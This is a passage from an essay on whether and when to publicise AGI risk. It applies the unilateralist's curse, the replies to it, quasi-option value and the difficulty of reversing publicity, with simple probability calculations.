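When estimates are this close to zero, honest people can disagree about whether the net effect is good or bad, and any one of them can publish alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too much action. In their model, several people who care only about the common good can each launch a project that would affect everyone. Each makes an independent estimate of the project's value, which may be too high or too low. If the project is harmful, the person most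 likely to launch it is the one who has overestimated its value most.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project is good, and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − 0.84^N

The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The quiet field fits these assumptions if campaigners' estimates typically miss by about 1.1 points, the size of the harm. If five organisations could each start a national campaign there, at least one probably would, even if the other four correctly decided against it.

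The model assumes that people make mistakes independently. AGI campaigners read many of the same essays and know one another, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they all made exactly the same mistake, five organisations would launch the campaign only 16% of the time, but nobody would be left to point out the error.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before they decide, or they can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. People can also vote, and on the assumptions above, a majority of five would wrongly approve the project about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any one of them could go ahead alone.

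Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines. But a vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it might be fairer to include everyone the project would affect, which for AGI would mean a great many people who don't run campaigns.

The same problem works in reverse when one person can block a project. If five states could each veto a treaty with a true value of +1, and each estimated that value with the same kind of error, at least one would block it 58% of the time even if none was selfish. Because one speaker can publicize AGI but a treaty needs every important state, the errors of well-meaning people tend to produce too many harmful announcements and too few good agreements.

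Bostrom and colleagues offer the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make a bomb of unprecedented power and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one and confided in colleagues, which, by Bostrom and colleagues' account, triggered the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. The account may give Rotblat too much credit, because the British government acted on the calculation by Frisch and Peierls. Rotblat also correctly expected other scientists to reach the same result, so his silence would have worked only if they had stayed silent too.

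A reply on LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who act alone have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a report of incoming American missiles to be false. The post argues that fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already hold most people back, so a rule favouring conformity would only hold them back further. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done good overall, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. A commenter on the post proposed "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise.

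Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, takes a position between them. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he observes that institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a chemist should pass on a promising malaria drug despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI is all three.

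Legislators and courts can stop a law but seldom a new AI company, so the checks that Armstrong relies on slow the good effects of a warning about AGI more than the harmful ones. This gives a speaker reason to want a wider margin of expected benefit over harm before addressing an audience that could start racing to build AGI, though the reason is weaker when many others are already making the same point.

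### What waiting is worth

OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision that can't be undone. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse and the delay brings new knowledge. A campaigner who would know no more next year than now gains none of this value by waiting.

Suppose a campaigner thinks the hard race with some hope and the hard race with almost no hope are equally likely. Acting now lowers the risk by 0.6 points or raises it by 0.3, an average reduction of 0.15. If the campaigner could wait a year, learn which world this is, and act only in the hopeful one, the average reduction would be 0.3, twice as much. But a campaign that starts a year late may achieve less. If it keeps a share k of its benefit, waiting is better when

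0.3 × k > 0.15

so k must be above one half. If the year's evidence points the right way only 80% of the time, waiting and following it gives 0.21 × k, and k must be above 0.71.

If AGI is fifteen years away, a year's delay might reduce the benefit by a few percent, and waiting is clearly better. If AGI is two years away and a rule needs eighteen months, a year's delay leaves the rule no time to work, so k is zero. The campaigner then has to act on the current guess or give up. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, that warming and its damage grow while governments wait to learn more.

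It also matters how hard publicity is to reverse. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, considers advocates who make an issue salient to policymakers and later decide that this was a mistake. If they stop, their effect shrinks with time, because either other priorities push the issue back down the agenda or it stays high but would have risen anyway. Undoing the effect deliberately is harder. They could explain their change of mind to the people they had convinced, but MichaelA found it difficult to think of methods that would achieve much without misleading anyone.

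Waiting also keeps the choice open only if others wait. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), a paper on social movement strategy, shows that a group that repeatedly gets the chance to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody breaks a shared silence about AGI, the silence has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. A cautious speaker may therefore wait for better information and find that a careless one has already raised the subject. This makes waiting less valuable when AGI is far off and few people have heard of it, which is when waiting otherwise looks best.

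The same essay recommends testing a strategy on a small scale first. For AGI, a campaigner could try two versions of a message on a few hundred people before buying any advertisements, which takes weeks and adds almost nothing to public attention. Such tests can improve an estimate of c for voters, but not of S or T, which depend on what companies and governments do. A campaigner can learn about those only by watching events, which uses up months.
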